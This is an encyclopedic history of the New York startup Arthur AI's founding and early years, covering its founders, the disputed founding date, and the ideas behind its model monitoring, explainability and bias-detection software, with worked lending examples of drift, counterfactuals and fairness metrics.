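# The founding and early history of Arthur AI, 2018 to 2020

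## The founders, the first team and the date of founding

Arthur AI is a New York company that sells software for monitoring machine learning models after deployment. Its name also appears as Arthur, ArthurAI and Arthur.ai. Adam Wenchel, who had run an artificial intelligence group at the bank Capital One, started it in 2018 or 2019 with a small team from the bank, the University of Maryland and the New York startup Clarifai. *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding* (Glover, 2019) dates the public launch to December 11, 2019.

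A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past data, called its training data, to make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Mike Volpi, a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures and an early investor in Arthur, explains that a developer writes ordinary software as explicit commands, while a model finds patterns in data and predicts from them. Priscilla Alexander, Arthur's vice president of engineering in its early years, told Chivot in *5 Q's for Priscilla Alexander, Vice President of Engineering at ArthurAI* that all models take an input, run calculations and return an output. The input is usually a table of data, an image or a piece of text, and the output is often a single number or a label.

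A model is in production when an organization uses it for real decisions, rather than still building or testing it. Many models are also black boxes, meaning a person can see their inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other. A black-box lending model may turn down an applicant without anyone at the bank being able to explain why.

### Adam Wenchel before Arthur

Wenchel earned a computer science degree at the University of Maryland in 1999. The fullest account of his career is *Adventures in AI* (2025), a profile the university published before he spoke at its commencement. It relies largely on his own recollections. One of his professors, James Hendler, had become a program manager at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Wenchel joined him there as a senior to do AI research and stayed on after graduating. He told the university that AI was not a fashionable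 subject then.

In 2000, aged 24, he left to lead software development at HeyMax Interactive, a social networking startup that failed. He then held senior engineering posts at several young companies. His profile on The Org, a website of company organization charts, lists him as senior vice president of engineering at Govolution, chief technology officer of the education company Everfi and executive vice president of engineering at the cybersecurity company Endgame. For part of 2012 he also chaired a White House working group on secure authentication in schools.

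In 2014 Wenchel founded Anax Security, which used AI to detect and block cyberattacks. Capital One bought it a year later. The university, Index and Arthur's 2020 pitch deck, *Take Control of your AI Operations*, all mention the sale, but Wenchel was probably the source for all three. None gives a price, and one search found no independent report of the deal.

At Capital One, Wenchel became vice president of AI and data innovation. In a 2023 interview with Work-Bench, another of Arthur's early investors, he said he had worked with the bank's chief executive and chief information officer to start its AI division, the Center for Machine Learning, and had expanded it to nearly 300 people. Keegan Hines, who joined the center in 2017 and later followed Wenchel to Arthur, says in his CV that it grew from 10 employees to more than 150. Hines lists that growth under a job that ended in 2018, so he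 and Wenchel may be counting at different dates. In the 2018 TWIML AI podcast episode *Data Innovation & AI at Capital One with Adam Wenchel*, Wenchel discussed the bank's AI work on fraud detection, money laundering, customer service and the automation of back-office tasks.

Wenchel traces Arthur to his time at the bank, where his group was deploying models for credit decisions, cybersecurity and fraud detection. He told Work-Bench that he could find no product for monitoring or explaining them, "and it kept me awake at night". Volpi adds that the credit models came under complex regulatory and compliance requirements, so Wenchel's team built its own system to monitor the bank's models for bias and other failures.

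The two versions are consistent if the team built a tool for itself that no vendor sold. Alexander, who worked at the same bank, told Chivot that teams that automated their monitoring at all wrote custom tools, which solved only part of the problem. Volpi does not describe how the Capital One system worked. He was writing on December 9, 2020, to announce that Index would lead Arthur's next funding round, and he presented Wenchel as an example of the kind of founder his firm prefers, one who has already faced the problem in a previous job.

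### The colleagues

Arthur's chief scientist came from the University of Maryland, and connections there helped bring in its lead investor. Wenchel became chair of the university's computer science advisory board in 2017, after working with the department on behalf of Capital One. John Dickerson, the chief scientist, taught in that department and had studied computer science and mathematics at Maryland as an undergraduate. The Org's *John Dickerson* dates his faculty post to August 2016. Volpi writes that he met Wenchel through academic connections at the university and then learned that Wenchel had started a company with Dickerson.

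Dickerson received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2016 and does research between computer science and economics, according to the University of Maryland's *John Dickerson*. One of his subjects is kidney exchange, which helps patients who have a relative willing to give a kidney but not a biological match. An exchange pools many such pairs, and the computational task is to find the set of swaps among them that does the most good. His speaker biography at AI Council, an engineering conference, says his work on organ exchange set policy across the United States, and it lists projects on blood donation and online advertising markets. Work-Bench's *Bringing Trust and Transparency To ML*, which announced the firm's investment in Arthur, cited his experience with heavily regulated and scrutinized uses of algorithms. Arthur's pitch deck billed him as an expert on fairness in machine learning.

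Alexander had been a director at Capital One's Center for Machine Learning, where she led teams that built models for the credit card business. She had previously been a lead architect at Red Hat and vice president of engineering at Learning Objects. She told Chivot that checking incoming data at the bank was often tedious manual work, and that her business colleagues kept asking why a model had made a given decision. She wondered why no tool existed to do this work for her.

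Hines holds a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of Texas at Austin. He worked on anomaly detection for computer networks at IronNet Cybersecurity, then moved to Capital One, where he founded and led a machine learning research team from 2018 to 2020. The team's research included explainable AI. Work-Bench credits Wenchel and Alexander with pioneering the bank's efforts in the same field, so three of the five people in this account had worked on explainable AI at Capital One.

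Liz O'Sullivan came from the commercial side of the industry. In early 2017 she joined Clarifai, which makes software that recognizes objects in images. Sources differ on her title there. UNC Alumni lists her as director of customer solutions, Arthur's deck as head of partnerships and customer success, and a biography at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) as head of image annotations.

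Fortune (2019) reported that Clarifai was one of several companies working on Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance program, and was developing tools for aerial photography and object detection. Its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, had explained in a June 2018 blog post why the company took military work, according to KQED. O'Sullivan came to believe that the technology could end up in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike.

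In January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to Zeiler. In her essay for the ACLU, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she recalls asking him to sign a pledge by AI researchers never to help develop autonomous weapons. Fortune describes a letter on behalf of a group of employees that asked whether the technology would be used in weapons and sought ethical commitments. Zeiler replied at a company meeting. O'Sullivan writes that he was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the government, while Fortune reports he said Clarifai would probably provide it. She quit the next day.

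Her essay, published on March 6, 2019, lists six objections to autonomous weapons. One is the black-box problem, which is that even the programmers often cannot tell why an algorithm reached its result. Her next job was related to this problem. The ICRAC biography describes her as co-founder of an "AI explainability startup" that was still in stealth mode (not yet publicly announced), so the biography must predate Arthur's public launch.

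In the essay, O'Sullivan refused to work for any company that took part in Maven or otherwise contributed dual-use research to the Pentagon, but Work-Bench's later investment post lists the US Air Force as an Arthur customer. The sale did not clearly break her rule, because selling monitoring software is not weapons research and Work-Bench does not identify the Air Force models involved. O'Sullivan later left Arthur, and The Markup introduced her as the new chief executive of Parity, a company working on model risk and the governance of algorithms.

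### 2018 or 2019

Arthur gives its founding year as 2018 in the announcement of its second funding round (Arthur, 2020). AlleyWatch's *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution*, an interview with Wenchel from the same month, gives the same year. In Arthur's *We've Just Raised Our Series A, and the Journey is Just Beginning*, Wenchel wrote that he and three colleagues had founded the company "two years ago", which would put the founding near the end of 2018.

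Other sources give 2019. The University of Maryland's profile of Wenchel gives that as the year he launched Arthur, and TechCrunch also wrote in 2022 that the company launched in 2019. Neither necessarily contradicts the company's account, since a business can exist for months before it launches, and Arthur launched publicly in December 2019. Forge's *Arthur IPO*, a page on a site for trading shares in private companies, conflicts more clearly because it gives 2019 as the year of founding. The Org's staff profiles list March 2019 as the start date for both Wenchel and Dickerson at Arthur.

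The founders' other jobs narrow the possible founding dates. TWIML AI introduced Wenchel as a Capital One vice president on June 4, 2018, which makes a start in the first half of that year unlikely. O'Sullivan was still at Clarifai in January 2019, and Hines stayed at Capital One until 2020. Wenchel's statement that he founded the company with "John, Liz, Keegan" two years before December 2020 therefore cannot mean that all four were working there by the end of 2018; at most, some of them had agreed on a plan.

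The funding history is less helpful for dating the founding. Wenchel told AlleyWatch that the company ran for its first six months without outside capital, and Arthur dates its seed round, the first sizeable sale of shares to investors, to 2019. The company would therefore have started in 2018 if the round came early in 2019, but in 2019 if it came late that year. Volpi's account doesn't settle the date either. He wrote in December 2020 that Index had joined the seed round "two years ago", then a few lines later that the team had impressed the firm over the last year and a half.

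An official record could give a better founding date. A certificate of incorporation is dated, and Form D, the notice that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately, includes the year of incorporation if it falls within the past five years. One search found no Form D from Arthur, and the state registers of companies have not been searched. The earliest firm date in an official document comes from a patent application. *Machine Learning Monitoring Systems And Methods* (Wenchel, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) traces the invention to a provisional application of December 10, 2019, the day before the public launch. The team had started work by then, but the filing does not show when.

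The founders most likely decided to start the company in late 2018, with full-time work beginning around March 2019 and a public launch that December. This sequence is inferred from people's careers, and an incorporation date could prove it wrong.

### Founders and early hires

The lists of founders disagree as well, though only about two people.

| Account | Wenchel | Dickerson | O'Sullivan | Alexander | Hines |
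|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-Bench, seed announcement | Founding team | Founding team | Founding team | Founding team | Not named |
| Arthur, press release, December 2020 | Co-founder | Co-founder | Co-founder | Not named | Co-founder |
| Arthur, Wenchel's post on the same round | Founder | Founder | Founder | Not named | Founder |
| Index Ventures, December 2020 | Started the company | Started it with Wenchel | Team member | Not named | Later hire |
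| Forge, undated | Founder | Founder | Founder | Founder | Not named |

The evidence on Hines favors Index's account. According to his CV, he joined in 2020, "at seed stage", when Arthur had five employees. He lists his title as vice president of machine learning and does not call himself a founder of Arthur, although he does call himself co-founder of a security conference. Companies sometimes call senior early hires co-founders, and that may have happened here.

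Judging by the early record, Alexander has the better claim to be a founder. Work-Bench included her in the founding team when it announced the seed investment, and she referred to "our co-founders, like myself" when speaking to Chivot. Neither Arthur nor Index mentioned her in December 2020, however. She may have left by then, but no account gives a departure date or a reason for the omission. The full patent application, which Arthur filed the day it announced its funding, lists her as an inventor. This shows that she contributed to the invention, but she may no longer have worked at Arthur when it was filed.

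In his post, Wenchel names four founders, himself included, and then recalls a "little founding team of five". The fifth was probably Alexander, because Arthur's June 2020 pitch deck shows these five people as the whole leadership team, and the patent application credits the same five.

Wenchel was still Arthur's chief executive in 2025, according to the University of Maryland. Dickerson is chief executive of Mozilla.ai, according to AI Council's 2026 listing. Hines was at Microsoft by May 2025, when he published *OMNIGUARD* with Verma and colleagues. O'Sullivan heads Vera, an AI reliability company, according to an undated speaker page at Northern Kentucky University. One search found no current post for Alexander.

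## Monitoring models in production, and the case for buying it

Model monitoring means continuously measuring a production model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, and sending alerts when they change. When Arthur launched in December 2019, Wenchel told TechCrunch, in remarks Glover quotes, that customers could use the software to know their models were "not going off the rails".

Developers also test a model before release, usually on past data that they kept out of its training. In *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) warn that a good score on such a test does not guarantee good results in live use. They explain that monitoring often relies on statistics about the inputs because developers seldom have the right answers for live cases, as they do for every test case.

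Companies already monitored their ordinary software. Baker (2019) reports in *Machine Learning Model Performance Company Arthur Raises $3.3 Million* that Wenchel compared Arthur to New Relic and Datadog, which sell tools for this, but said Arthur tracked models rather than systems. On the software engineering podcast SE Radio, the engineer Andy Dang gave latency, the time a program takes to answer a request, as a typical measure for ordinary software. But a model can answer quickly and produce no error message while its predictions are wrong, as when a lending model approves the wrong applicants.

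### How the platform worked

Arthur's June 2020 pitch deck describes a design much like that of ordinary software monitoring. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, alongside each model to send data about the model's activity to a central platform. The platform tracks accuracy, data drift and the stability of predictions, and provides explanations and fairness measures. It also looks for anomalies, sends alerts and keeps an audit log that staff can inspect later. Staff can read the results on screen or pull them into other software.

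Arthur expected the results to help operations staff resolve incidents faster, give data scientists tools for finding faults and feedback on their designs, and let compliance staff oversee and audit the models.

Alexander told Chivot that about 90 percent of Arthur's metrics required no knowledge of a model's inner workings. A customer could therefore connect a model with a few lines of code, although Alexander's team needed about three versions of its development kit to make it that simple. The platform could run as an online service, in a customer's own cloud account, or in a data center with no internet access. Customers who ran it themselves kept full control of their data.

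The deck gives no formulas or alert thresholds. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, a walkthrough of a rival product from Amazon's cloud computing business, shows in more detail how a tool of this kind works:

1. The tool captures a chosen fraction of the model's live inputs and, if the customer wishes, its predictions.
2. It calculates statistics for the training data, such as the average and range of each input and how often a value is missing. These form the baseline.
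3. On a schedule, it compares the captured data with the baseline.
4. It reports each input that breaks a rule or has moved too far, and the customer can set an alarm on the result.

In the demonstration, Julien Simon of AWS sent random values to a model that predicts which customers will leave. The tool flagged a fractional value in a field meant for whole numbers and reported drift in the number of customer service calls.

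### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs compared with the data it was trained on. This happens to a lender's model if, for example, the lender starts to receive more applications from hourly workers. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts, such as when the same kinds of people apply but self-employed borrowers begin to default more often.

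One common measure of data drift is the population stability index. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the values of an input into groups and compares each group's share of the training data, *t*, with its share in use, *u*:

index = sum over all groups of (*u* − *t*) × ln(*u* / *t*)

The index is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The illustrative example below, which is not Arthur's documented method, concerns a lender whose applicants fall into three groups.

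| Applicants | Share in training | Share in use | *u* − *t* | ln(*u* / *t*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| Self-employed | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hourly | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.24 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift, so someone would normally investigate a value of 0.24.

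Suppose the model predicts that salaried and self-employed applicants will repay and that hourly workers will default. Its predictions are correct for 90 percent of the salaried group, 80 percent of the self-employed and 60 percent of the hourly workers. Its overall accuracy falls from 81 percent with the training shares to 75 percent with the new shares, because the lender now sees more of the applicants for whom the model is least accurate.

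Now suppose the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20 percent, but a recession cuts the proportion of self-employed borrowers who repay from 80 to 40 percent. The index stays at zero and the model's predictions do not change, because the inputs are the same, but its accuracy falls from 81 to 69 percent. The loss is twice as large as in the first case, and a tool that compares only inputs and predictions would miss it.

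### The argument for a separate firm

Arthur and its investors made their case in pieces, across the pitch deck, interviews and funding announcements. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Models get worse after release.
2. Companies cannot see this happening.
3. The unseen errors cost enough to justify paying for a tool.
4. A specialist whose product works on any platform monitors models better than in-house tools or those of cloud providers.
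5. Therefore, large companies should buy monitoring from a separate firm.

### Evidence that models get worse

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Wenchel told the Wall Street Journal that some customers' models had drifted about 20 times more than usual over the previous three months. The newspaper published the story on June 10, 2020, and Arthur reprinted it in its pitch deck.

According to Wenchel, the software detected an anomaly when a model's predictions shifted significantly from its earlier results, or when the data it was using shifted. Either could happen without a wrong prediction, so his figure suggests that customers' data or predictions changed far more than usual, but not that their models made 20 times as many mistakes. The story does not give the usual rate of anomalies, the number of customers affected, or how large a shift had to be to count as an anomaly.

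The figure is easy to misread because "drift" has two meanings. Volpi, writing for Index Ventures, uses it for a model that makes more and more erroneous predictions over time, so drift in his sense always means a loss of accuracy. The Journal uses it for new data that looks less like the training data, which may do no harm. In a December 2020 post for Arthur AI, Wenchel wrote of data drift that "renders model predictions useless". That can happen, but in the lending example the model lost only six percentage points of accuracy despite a sizeable drift.

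Other people in the Journal's story support the general point. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said models that used unemployment data were "all out of whack now". Apoorv Saxena, JPMorgan's head of AI technology, said many models need monitoring for deterioration, and that in volatile times companies must halt or retrain some of them to avoid wrong predictions. He declined to say which models the bank had retrained. These accounts are credible, but they come from an exceptional few months and don't show how quickly a typical model declines in a normal year.

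The story also describes a pilot that the health insurer Humana had begun with Arthur in May 2020. It covered one model that predicted which customers might run short of food, so that Humana could send them packages, and another that predicted who might be lonely and need psychological support. Slawek Kierner, Humana's senior vice president of data and analytics, said Arthur would help his data scientists find the models that were drifting most, and that programmers could then adjust them by hand. The pilot was about a month old, and the story gives no results.

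### What companies could already see

Alexander's experience at Capital One partly supports the claim that companies could not see their models failing. She told Chivot that organizations tend to "let the model figure it out" once it is in production, because some models are complex and opaque, good monitoring is hard and expensive to build, and engineers do not find the work engaging.

But her own team checked its models' decisions, because it had to protect customers and comply with banking rules. This and the system Wenchel's group built make Capital One a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. JPMorgan is another, since the Journal reported that the bank used monitoring software and had data scientists work out what had changed.

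Large technology companies had also built their own systems for running models. Fiddler, a competing startup, listed examples at Facebook, Google, Uber, Netflix, Twitter and Airbnb in the post announcing its founding. Volpi argues that most other companies lack the staff or money to do the same. AWS similarly says that experts can build drift detection themselves, but only at great expense.

This evidence better supports a weaker claim, that companies could monitor their models but doing it well took skilled people away from other work. That is still a reason to buy a tool, though a less persuasive one for the biggest banks, which had the most to lose and the means to build their own.

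### The cost of unseen errors

Work-Bench wrote that "millions of dollars in revenues" were at risk if a model went wrong. Wenchel told AlleyWatch that companies needed alerts before small inaccuracies became "million-dollar problems". Neither gave an example of a company that had lost that much because of an unmonitored model, and both had a financial interest in the claim.

The claim is plausible for a model that makes many decisions, because a small error repeats with each one. Whether monitoring pays depends on how likely a serious error is, how much it would cost and how much of that cost an earlier warning would save. In a hypothetical case, if a bank faces a 10 percent chance each year of a $5 million error, and a warning would save half the loss, monitoring is worth about $250,000 a year to the bank. Arthur's deck gives no price to compare with that figure. A buyer would also have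 to count the staff time spent on alerts.

Alerts have no value if nobody acts on them. In *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, Vanian (2021) compares buying monitoring tools without acting on their alerts to buying cybersecurity software and ignoring its warnings.

### False alarms and late outcomes

A drift alarm can go off even when a model has become more accurate. In the lending example, suppose the shares had moved the other way, from 30, 30 and 40 percent in training to 50, 30 and 20 percent in use. The index would again be 0.24, because the formula gives the same result in both directions, but accuracy would rise from 75 to 81 percent.

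The problem grows with the number of inputs. If a tool checks 200 inputs a day and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, staff can expect two false alarms daily. In *AI Monitoring & Explainability*, a set of conference slides, Datta (2022) asks whether a 5 percent shift in "feature 28" matters.

Sellers of monitoring tools reply that software can help sort the harmful shifts from the harmless ones. Fiddler acknowledges that data scientists must decide whether to act on drift. It proposes showing them which inputs caused a change in the model's predictions, so that they can put off dealing with a shift in an input the model barely uses. Datta also recommends finding the cause first, and warns that blind retraining is often not the best response. IBM's *Monitor the model with Watson OpenScale* describes a tool that looks for data likely to lower accuracy as well as data that differs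 from the training set.

Someone still has to choose how much drift triggers an alert. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, a 2026 notice to customers, offers several sample monitoring systems with different default settings. One sends an alert when more than 30 percent of a model's inputs have drifted, and another when more than 5 percent have. If 3 of a model's 40 inputs drift, only the second sends an alert.

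The other main difficulty is that true outcomes arrive late. Fiddler points out that a lender may not learn of a default until months after approving the loan, and until then nobody can calculate the model's real accuracy. Fiddler says practitioners use substitutes in the meantime, such as the model's prediction scores. These can reveal some failures, but not the one caused by the recession in the lending example, where neither the inputs nor the predictions changed.

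The more reliable remedy is to wait for the outcomes and match each one to the original prediction. AWS includes a method for this in its 2026 samples, with a separate alert that goes off by default when accuracy drops below 80 percent. This method would catch both declines in the lending example, but only after enough borrowers had defaulted.

Some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether an applicant rejected by a lender would have repaid. Humana's food model probably had a related problem. If the company sent a package to someone who was about to run short, that person might then have enough food, and the correct prediction would look like a mistake.

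Drift alarms come earlier than accuracy alarms but are less reliable, so a company has reason to use both. Neither Fiddler nor AWS reports how often a drift alarm precedes a real loss of accuracy, so a customer would have to measure that on its own models.

### Arthur and its rivals

Rival products predate Arthur's, although Work-Bench called Arthur "the first production AI monitoring platform" when it announced its investment and again about three years later.

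IBM announced AI OpenScale on October 16, 2018, around the time Arthur's founders were probably deciding to start their company. IBM's *New open and scalable platform makes it easy to use AI* (2018) called the product "the first of its kind" and said it could detect bias in AI applications while they were running. AIwire's *IBM Seeks Transparency into AI Decision Making* (2018) reports that the product was released that December and logged every prediction. IBM (2019) announced drift detection for the product, by then named Watson OpenScale, on October 21, 2019. The tool compared production data with training data and sent an alert when drift passed a threshold set by the user. IBM had released a joint version with the accounting firm KPMG a month earlier.

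Fiddler began in October 2018. It was already offering to "continuously monitor" models in production in a post about its Series A funding, which it dates to September 25, 2019. Amazon's Model Monitor came last of the three but also preceded Arthur's launch on December 11. TechCentral.ie's *AWS beefs up SageMaker machine learning* (2019) covered the new feature on December 6.

Work-Bench may have meant that Arthur was the first company to sell only monitoring, which is narrower than what it wrote but could be true. Wenchel told AlleyWatch that monitoring was Arthur's "singular focus", while IBM's product also included a tool for building neural networks. Fiddler presented itself mainly as an explainability company and launched its own drift and outlier detection only during the pandemic.

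Wenchel's main argument for choosing Arthur was that it was platform-agnostic, meaning that it could monitor models wherever they ran and show them all on one dashboard. Alexander told Chivot that this mattered to large companies because they often have several data science teams with different tools, while one central office manages the risk from all their models. Volpi expected such companies to assemble their AI systems from the best individual products rather than buy everything from one supplier.

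The argument works well against Amazon. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, by Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, describes a tool for monitoring models hosted on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service. A bank that also ran models on Microsoft's cloud or in its own data center would have needed another tool for those.

Arthur was not alone in monitoring models across different platforms, since several competitors did too. AIwire reported in 2018 that IBM's product supported models on both Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Fiddler worked with models built in many common tools, including SageMaker. IDevNews' *Domino Battles ML "Model Drift" with Domino Model Monitor* said that Domino Data Lab's product monitored models "regardless of where those models were developed or deployed". Companies with capable engineers could also use the open-source tools that Klaise and colleagues described in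 July 2020.

Wenchel also told AlleyWatch that Arthur allowed more customization of monitoring and alerts than the major cloud providers did. In the pitch deck, Arthur called its product the only monitoring platform that was "fully enterprise ready", citing its scale, security and ease of deployment, but did not compare it with named rivals. Vanian noted in 2021 that IBM, Microsoft and Google had sold AI services for longer and had more customers.

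AWS has since set July 30, 2026 as the date for closing its own monitoring tool, Model Monitor, to new customers, and it plans no new features for existing ones. This lends some support to Wenchel's doubts about the cloud providers' tools. However, AWS recommends replacing Model Monitor with open-source programs and Amazon services that customers run in their own accounts, not with a platform from a separate monitoring company.

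## Explainability and bias detection

In its June 2020 pitch deck, Arthur named performance, explainability and bias detection as "three pillars". Explainability is the ability to say which inputs led a model to an output, for one prediction or for the model as a whole. Bias detection means comparing a model's decisions or errors across groups of people, using a stated measure of fairness.

A company can have explainability without bias detection, or the reverse. A bank may know exactly why its model rejected each applicant without noticing that it rejects far more women than men. Or it may find that gap without knowing which inputs caused it.

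### Why banks and insurers wanted them

Federal law requires American lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview from a nonprofit research center. Regulators discourage lenders from giving more than four or five reasons. Lenders have traditionally taken these reasons from the weights in simple statistical models, but a complex model has no short list of weights to read.

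Alexander told Chivot that many banks would love the extra accuracy of deep learning, which uses large neural networks, but often could not explain its decisions. Work-Bench had heard the same complaint from corporate data executives. For these buyers, an explanation tool was partly a way to get a more accurate model approved.

Fair lending law creates a similar demand for bias detection. As FinRegLab described it in 2023, the law generally forbids disparate treatment, which includes using race or sex in a lending model. It also forbids disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group much more than others, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

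Health insurers had a different problem because their models may need sex as an input. Alexander pointed out that sex is an important indicator of disease risk. An insurer whose model needs this input cannot simply ban it, and has to check how the model's results differ between groups.

She said Arthur's software could calculate differences in outcomes across hundreds or thousands of subgroups and identify the inputs behind them. The customer could then apply a technique to reduce the gap, and the software automated some of these techniques. Alexander wanted people to choose the technique because a fix may lower the model's accuracy or make results slightly worse for another group. The customer also had to keep monitoring to see whether the fix kept working.

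### Two ways to explain a prediction

An invented credit model shows how explanations of a single prediction work:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of dollars − 2 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of $44,000 and 3 missed payments scores 22 − 6 = 16, so the lender turns them down.

An attribution explanation compares the applicant with a baseline and divides the difference in score among the inputs. Here the baseline is an applicant who earns $50,000, has missed 1 payment and scores 23.

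| Input | Applicant | Baseline | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 44 | 50 | 0.5 × (44 − 50) | −3 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −2 × (3 − 1) | −4 |
| Score | 16 | 23 | 16 − 23 | −7 |

Missed payments come out as the main reason for the rejection, but that ranking depends on the baseline. If the baseline is someone who earns $60,000 and has missed 2 payments, income contributes −8 and missed payments contribute −2, so income becomes the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same model and applicant.

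A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with an income of $52,000, with 1 missed payment instead of 3, or with both an income of $48,000 and 2 missed payments.

Alexander told Chivot that Arthur could tell customers "how much each feature impacted a prediction", which describes feature attribution. Neither she nor the pitch deck mentioned counterfactual explanations as part of the product. Wenchel told AlleyWatch that the explanations worked even for black-box models.

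Two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, need only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's inputs with values from other people's records, then restores the real value of one input and measures how the prediction changes. It averages that change over combinations of the other inputs. A model with 10 inputs has 512 such combinations for each input, and a model with 40 has about 550 billion, so SHAP tools usually estimate the average from a random sample.

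Explanations can also help developers find faults. Arthur worked with Dumbarton Oaks, a Harvard institute for Byzantine studies, on a model that labeled photographs of ruins in Syria. The software showed which pixels had influenced each label. Alexander said this revealed where the training examples were inadequate and greatly improved the model's accuracy, though she gave no figures.

### The 2020 review of counterfactual explanations

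Two of Arthur's leaders helped write an early survey of the counterfactual method. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers that proposed algorithms for generating such explanations. Arthur owned the resulting intellectual property. Sahil Verma, the lead author, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Arthur's *Research & Development* page lists him as a research fellow.

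Most of the reviewed work builds on a 2017 formulation by Wachter and colleagues. Given an applicant *x* and a model *f*, the algorithm looks for the closest alternative *x′* that gets the desired outcome *y′*:

minimize *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

The function *d* measures the distance between two applicants. In the credit example, the closest alternative depends on how *d* weighs $8,000 of income against two missed payments. If $1,000 and one missed payment each count as one unit, removing two missed payments is the smaller change. But the applicant cannot go back and make those payments, and may be able to earn more.

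Researchers have therefore added conditions. The suggested change should involve only things the person can alter, and preferably few of them. The changed profile should resemble those of real people in the training data. It should also respect cause and effect, so if the change includes earning a new degree, the person's age should rise too.

Few algorithms met all these conditions. Of the 29 compared in the review's main table, ten accounted for what a person could change and three accounted for causes. Only one could explain decisions for new applicants without solving a new optimization problem each time.

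None of the 39 papers included a user study, which the review calls the gold standard for advice that people are meant to act on. So as of 2020, this research had not shown that counterfactual explanations helped rejected applicants get approved.

The review ends with 15 open problems, several of which matter to a lender:

- A counterfactual tells an applicant what to change but does not give the principal reason for the rejection.
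- It assumes the model will stay the same, although banks may update theirs every 12 to 18 months. An applicant who takes two years to reach $52,000 could face a different threshold.
- It may leave out what must not change. An applicant who switches jobs for higher pay could lose the credit they had for long employment.

According to an appendix on the law, it was "yet unclear" whether and how explanation techniques could satisfy legal requirements. This was more cautious than the sales argument that explainability would let banks adopt models that regulation had kept them from using.

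The three authors continued this work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites their 2021 paper on generating sequences of changes with less computation and a later version of the review, published with three more authors in ACM Computing Surveys in 2024.

### Choosing a fairness metric

Bias detection depends on what a company decides to compare. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

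| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 | 400 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 60% | 42% |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 80% | 80% |

One metric, the adverse impact ratio, divides the lower approval rate by the higher, which here gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. American employment guidance treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign of discrimination, and people who test lending models have borrowed this rule of thumb. The model fails this test but passes on equal opportunity, a metric that compares only the applicants who would repay.

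The metrics conflict because the groups repay at different rates. Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would approve 700 people in group A and 500 in group B, a ratio of 0.71 that would also fail the four-fifths test. The lender could make its actual model pass both tests by approving 60 more people in group B who will default, but this would leave those borrowers with debts they cannot repay.

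In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) found similar conflicts in real lending models, whose ranking depended on the measure of disparity used. This agrees with earlier theoretical work showing that a model generally cannot satisfy every notion of fairness at once.

Software can calculate all these measures, but someone at the company has to decide which one to use. The available data also limits the choice. The difference in outcomes that Alexander described is closest to the adverse impact ratio, which requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Equal opportunity also requires repayment data, which a lender doesn't have for applicants it rejects.

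### The Apple Card complaints

Work-Bench cited "the outrage at Apple Card's biased decisioning by Goldman Sachs" as evidence that companies needed Arthur. Goldman Sachs set the credit limits for the card, which launched in August 2019. On November 7, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He also complained that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap.

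The New York State Department of Financial Services did not find the bias that Work-Bench treated as a fact. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. The department used regression analysis, which can compare applicants while allowing for differences in their finances. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

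Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Goldman Sachs could identify the factors behind its decision for every person who complained to the department.

The department did fault the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not credit limits. The bank initially made cardholders wait six months to appeal, but it dropped that rule after the complaints and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

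The case therefore barely supports the claim that the bank needed a tool to discover bias. It better supports the need for explanations, although the bank could already produce them and had failed to give them to customers. Monitoring records might also have helped the bank answer the accusation sooner.

The finding also depends on the metric. Comparing people with equivalent credit records does not show whether women as a whole received lower limits, and the report gives no average limits by sex. The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, because credit histories reflect that discrimination.

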